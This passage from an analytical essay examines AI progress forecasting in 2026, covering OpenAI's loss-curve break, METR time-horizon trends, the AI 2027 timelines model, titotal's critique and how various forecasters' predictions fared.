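It is also harder to keep reducing loss than it looks. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest falls as a power of compute. In the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues used, halving that remaining part takes about 90 times as much compute. If better hardware and algorithms together multiply effective compute by 12 every year, a remaining loss of 0.40 falls to 0.27 after one year, 0.19 after two and 0.13 after three. Steady exponential growth in effective compute would therefore look like a slowdown on a chart of loss, whereas OpenAI's chart has the opposite shape.

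Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape may come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI's admission that the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens are 5% longer, each one is harder to guess, and a model that predicts text as well as before might have a loss of 0.525 instead of 0.500. That would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate and make the years before the break look too flat. But it could not explain the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI used the same tokens throughout that year.

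### Delayed research and scale

The pretraining of OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this stall explains most of the later acceleration. After failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, OpenAI could apply its accumulated research and computing power in a few large training runs close together. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the default that others need to beat.

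The numbers are consistent with this. On a straight line from GPT-3.5 to November 2026, loss falls by about 0.045 a year. OpenAI was a little under two years behind that line by February 2026, which is about as long as the delay that gw describes. This is only a rough check, because the line was drawn to pass through the latest results. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in loss should soon slow to something like 0.045 a year, while a lasting acceleration would keep it near 0.156.

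Anthropic's data offer another test, since its pretraining did not stall. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different data, so their losses can't be compared directly.

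This supports gw's explanation for much of the sevenfold figure, since Anthropic, which had not fallen behind, had a smaller break in its trend. But Anthropic still seems to have accelerated somewhat, and a delay at OpenAI can't explain that.

### Why loss has a break and the indices do not

If better prediction makes models more capable, a sevenfold speed-up in loss improvement should also appear in capability scores. In a December 5 note, METR reports that neither ECI nor its own METR Capability Index (MCI), introduced in the November study by Kinniment and colleagues, has a break at the corresponding time. By the chain rule, a difference in scale can't make a sharp break disappear, so capability must depend on something besides loss.

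One reason, according to Kaplan, is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, as measured by ECI among others, but barely changed the loss. Techkoll describes a related hypothesis from METR's note, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while reasoning and working on a task. ECI and MCI let models use these tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by thinking more effectively even if its pretraining is no better. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's progress has come from better pretraining and more effective thinking in different proportions over time.

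For example, suppose that in 2025 better use of output tokens added 14 index points and better pretraining added one. In 2026, pretraining improves seven times as fast and adds seven points. If better use of output tokens still adds 14, the index rises by 21 points instead of 15. That 40% speed-up would be easy to miss in a few months of noisy scores. If better use of output tokens adds only eight, the index rises by 15 points again. The trend in pretraining loss would break sharply in both cases, but overall progress would speed up only in the first.

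METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a kind of note it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. Someone could test it by giving OpenAI's older and newer models the same benchmarks with a tight limit on output tokens. The models would have little room to reason, so their scores should depend more on pretraining. If the explanation is right, a break in early 2026 should then become visible.

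## Gradual and accelerating scenarios, and how forecasts built on the trend have fared

Forecasting a takeoff requires extending a trend past the last measurement, and the result depends on the shape chosen for the trend. The table extends METR's November 2026 trend line, which stood at about 45 hours late that month, in four ways. In one row, the break in 2024 was temporary and horizons go back to doubling every seven months. In another, the newer pace of one doubling every 3.6 months lasts. In the other two, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is shorter than the one before.

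| Growth from late November 2026 | One working month | One working year | Months between the two | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | end of 2027 | February 2030 | 25 | never |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | June 2027 | July 2028 | 13 | never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | June 2027 | March 2028 | 9 | November 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | June 2027 | December 2027 | 6.5 | May 2028 |

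The table leaves out a single steady trend since 2019, because horizons have already outrun it.

The time it takes to go from a one-month to a one-year horizon is a rough guide to how gradual a takeoff would be. If it takes 25 months, people can study several generations of systems that do a month of work before one is released that does a year of work. If it takes six or seven months, they may see only two or three new models in between.

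The table also implies that METR's current task set could soon reveal a slowdown, but will probably be saturated before it can distinguish steady growth from rapid acceleration. The longest tasks take about 200 hours. Horizons reach that length in July 2027 if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, and in late June if each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, raised a similar worry in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He warned that long tasks are so expensive to build and time that METR might stop measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or heading for infinity.

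### A fast takeoff after steady growth

Steady growth up to the point where AI can do AI research doesn't rule out a fast takeoff afterward. The AI Futures Project therefore models the two periods differently. It uses the horizon trend to estimate when AI will do all of a company's coding. Once AI has taken over the rest of the research, the pace depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from results. Better taste speeds up research, but new ideas also get harder to find, and forecasters have to guess which effect is larger.

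Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, guessed that finding ideas would get harder faster than taste improved. With his central estimates, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

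METR's chart has little bearing on those guesses, but it matters far more for when the takeoff starts. When Kokotajlo switched from a superexponential horizon trend to an exponential one, his forecast date for fully automated coding moved five years later, to 2034. An exponential trend with a doubling time of about four months still gave 2030.

The start date and speed of takeoff may still be related. Across all the simulations, 17% had feedback at least as strong as *AI 2027* assumed, compared with 35% of those that reached a very capable automated coder in 2027. The difference is partly due to a correlation the forecasters built into the simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was right, since a later takeoff would start with far more compute and might be faster.

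### A steep horizon without an explosion

The opposite mistake is to treat a sharply rising horizon as proof of an explosion in capability. Suppose an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer but levels off at 49%, so its 50% horizon is finite. If its successor's success rate levels off at 51%, the successor's 50% horizon is infinite, even though it succeeds on only two more long tasks in every hundred.

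In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that horizons should grow superexponentially because METR defines them by human working time. They don't expect the same of every measure of capability, and one based on the number of steps in a task might behave differently. Their claim is also about growth relative to effective compute rather than calendar time. If compute growth slowed, horizons could grow superexponentially relative to compute and still follow a straight line on METR's chart.

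Horizons can also become extremely long for only one kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that horizons are already well into superexponential growth on software tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent can keep testing its work and fixing its mistakes on these tasks, so extra length matters less and less. On many other tasks, agents have worse judgment and often fail to notice their errors. If AI research requires a lot of judgment on tasks like these, a near-infinite horizon on easily checked software tasks wouldn't be enough to automate it.

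Cotra cites agents that wrote a browser and a C compiler and ported a large game in early 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours. Each project would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the measured horizon would suggest. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need to do it. If a team could do one person's year of work in two months, the task would be 2.6 doublings shorter on that scale. A sharp rise in horizons that came mostly from dividing up big projects would then look much smaller.

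### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast to use a superexponential horizon, describes a takeoff in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The timelines model published with it in April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its compute.

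The simpler of their two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% probability each, while Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave a 10% probability to growth slower than exponential. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

Jurkovic's central estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was six weeks of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland chose a high figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its baseliners are not the best people in their fields. The next table shows when horizons would reach each length, starting in March 2025 and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

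| Growth | Six weeks of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | November 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | August 2027 | March 2028 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 80. The exponential trend reaches the higher one almost two and a half years after the lower one, but the superexponential curve takes less than eight months to get from one to the other. Anyone who accepts the superexponential curve will therefore forecast an early date for a superhuman coder, almost regardless of what they think one requires.

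For every shape of growth, the model then added a speed-up from AI's own contribution to research. This method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. Their overall forecasts, which allowed for factors outside the models, were later, with medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Three professional forecasters together arrived at 2033.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the forecast depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to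 2035, but the single most likely date was still in mid-2026.

The 10% figure therefore mattered a lot, but the original model gave it no range of uncertainty. titotal also pointed out the supposedly exponential case wasn't exponential, because the speed-up from AI research applied to it too. A graph that members of the team had shared as the *AI 2027* prediction didn't come from the model. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough idea.

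To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results. Both fit about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critique ends with six curves that titotal considers defensible but does not endorse. The table lists when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

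| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's values and AI speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

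The two fastest curves have since failed. They predicted an 80% horizon of about 240 hours by mid-2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about an hour, nearly eight doublings short. The other four are harder to judge. Even the curve that levels off at ten hours is still consistent with the published 80% horizons, though titotal chose that limit arbitrarily.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several errors but defended the model. They made corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few small fixes of their own. These moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under this method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Nine months of the delay came from fixing a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up progress midway. With a speedup of 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times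 at the end, the code used 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* moves further from titotal on the shape of the curve. It says the original forecast should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. One of its main reasons is that AIs much more capable than people would have infinite horizons. The original forecast treated this as uncertain because METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, not whether they beat people. titotal noted that this was the forecast's only argument for a curve that goes to infinity. The response makes the argument more confidently but offers no new horizon data showing that the doubling time is shrinking.

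### The new model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, which moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 under Lifland's central values. About two years of the delay came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The rest came from slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and revised estimates of the horizon trend. Despite the later date, horizon growth in the new central case was still superexponential.

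During 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The table gives the median dates for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. This is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
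| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came largely from the horizon trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), because of METR's new task set and the results of newer models. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. That was a judgment about what a given horizon implies, which measuring horizons could not have confirmed.

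By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to rely less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they explain that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. They added two methods, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and another, their favorite, that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2 times and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and he thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028 without a superexponential curve. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates.

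The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

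This forecast depends heavily on METR's judgment that AI caused most of the speed-up, which outsiders can hardly check, and less on continued acceleration. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, they still forecast a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. One can therefore expect research automation very soon without believing the horizon trend is superexponential.

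### Forecasts against results

GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was early evidence against the published *AI 2027* curve. In the thread started by tdo, a member of the *AI 2027* team said that the curve was a simplified version of the model, apologized, and agreed that it was reasonable to judge the team by it. But the team member argued that GPT-5's result did not strongly contradict the original model.

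A rough calculation supports this. The table starts with 15 minutes in March 2025 and leaves out the speed-up from AI research. Including that speed-up would raise the forecasts made with the model's values.

| 80% horizon | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 25 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 33 minutes | 84 minutes |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 34 minutes | 99 minutes |
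| METR's estimate for the leading model | 25 minutes (GPT-5) | about an hour (Opus 4.6) |

GPT-5 matched the slow trend exactly, but its 95% interval was 8 to 65 minutes, which easily contains all three forecasts. Six months later, Opus 4.6 fell between the slow trend and the other two. The published curve was badly wrong, and the model's central values rose somewhat too fast. The results are almost no evidence about whether the doubling time was shrinking, because the exponential and superexponential versions were only 15 minutes apart after nearly a year.

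GPT-5 also led ryan_greenblatt to expect slower progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought o3 might have been a one-time jump, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. ryan_greenblatt also lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The predicted growth has turned out too slow. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5 would have brought horizons to between 16 and 25 hours by late November 2026, depending on which of METR's task sets is used for GPT-5. The trend line was at 45 hours by then, and on course to reach two working weeks in February 2027.

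ryan_greenblatt had also disagreed with Kokotajlo about superexponential growth. The question was whether it would halve the expected doubling time, to about 85 days, before AI could do one-month tasks with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo gave this about 35%, and ryan_greenblatt 10% or 15%, on the grounds that the skills people need for a week's work aren't enough for several months', while those for a few months' work are enough for years. METR's November interval runs from about 64 to 149 days, so the bet is still open. But by 2026, ryan_greenblatt had concluded, in the Redwood Research post, that easily checked software tasks were already past that point.

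Several people expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He leaned against the view that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of a superexponential curve, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks where he did not expect a superexponential trend.

The predicted slowdown has not come so far. If horizons had doubled every seven months after Claude Opus 4.5, they would have reached about 17 hours by late November 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview was already above 16 hours in the spring. This favors a lasting speedup over a temporary one, though the early-2026 essay that predicted the slowdown did not expect a full return to the old pace until 2027, which is still ahead.

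Cotra made the most precise forecast and revised it fastest. On January 14, 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher in case the faster growth was real. On March 5, after Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

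Cotra's original forecast seems to have been too low and the March guess too high. METR's November trend line reaches about 56 hours at the end of December, which is above Cotra's original 80th percentile but only a little over half of the March guess. Growing from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to the guess of 100 would take one doubling every three and a half months, almost exactly the pace that METR later estimated. The March guess probably started too high, since the same trend line passes through only about seven hours in February. However, the line doesn't measure any particular model, and the year's best could be well above it.

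These results count against the old seven-month trend and the steepest superexponential curves. They fit a faster exponential since 2024 and a mildly superexponential curve about equally well. The biggest changes of mind in November had little to do with the shape of the trend. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose earlier essay *Takeoff speeds* argued for a slow takeoff, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Both men were responding to METR's assessment of Anthropic, and many others remain skeptical.

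### Early automation and an explosion after it

Davidson argues that people should distinguish between two conclusions they draw from that assessment. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson considers the evidence strong for the first and moderate for the second.

An explosion requires a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating without more compute. More capable AI adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. If each doubling of capability doubles the total research effort, and the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, which leads to an explosion. If a shortage of compute for experiments means that effort grows to only 1.3 times its previous level, each doubling takes 15% longer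 than the one before, so there is no explosion even though AI still speeds up research.

The assessment changed Davidson's view most on how much research labor each gain in capability provides. Anthropic's AI labor had grown much more than Davidson would have expected from about two years' worth of progress on capability scores. The evidence that labor can substitute for compute is weaker. Progress roughly doubled although training compute did not grow faster, which counts against the view that extra labor barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not find or use them without bigger training runs.

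Davidson also thinks a given amount of research effort now produces somewhat more progress than expected. Overall, Davidson believes the evidence favors acceleration but "could still go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is.

Automation would speed up AI progress considerably even without an explosion. In an earlier version of the post, Davidson estimated that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast. If a 3.6-month doubling time shrank by the same factor, horizons would double every five to eight weeks and grow from one working month to one working year in four to six and a half months. METR's chart would then show another break followed by a steeper straight line.
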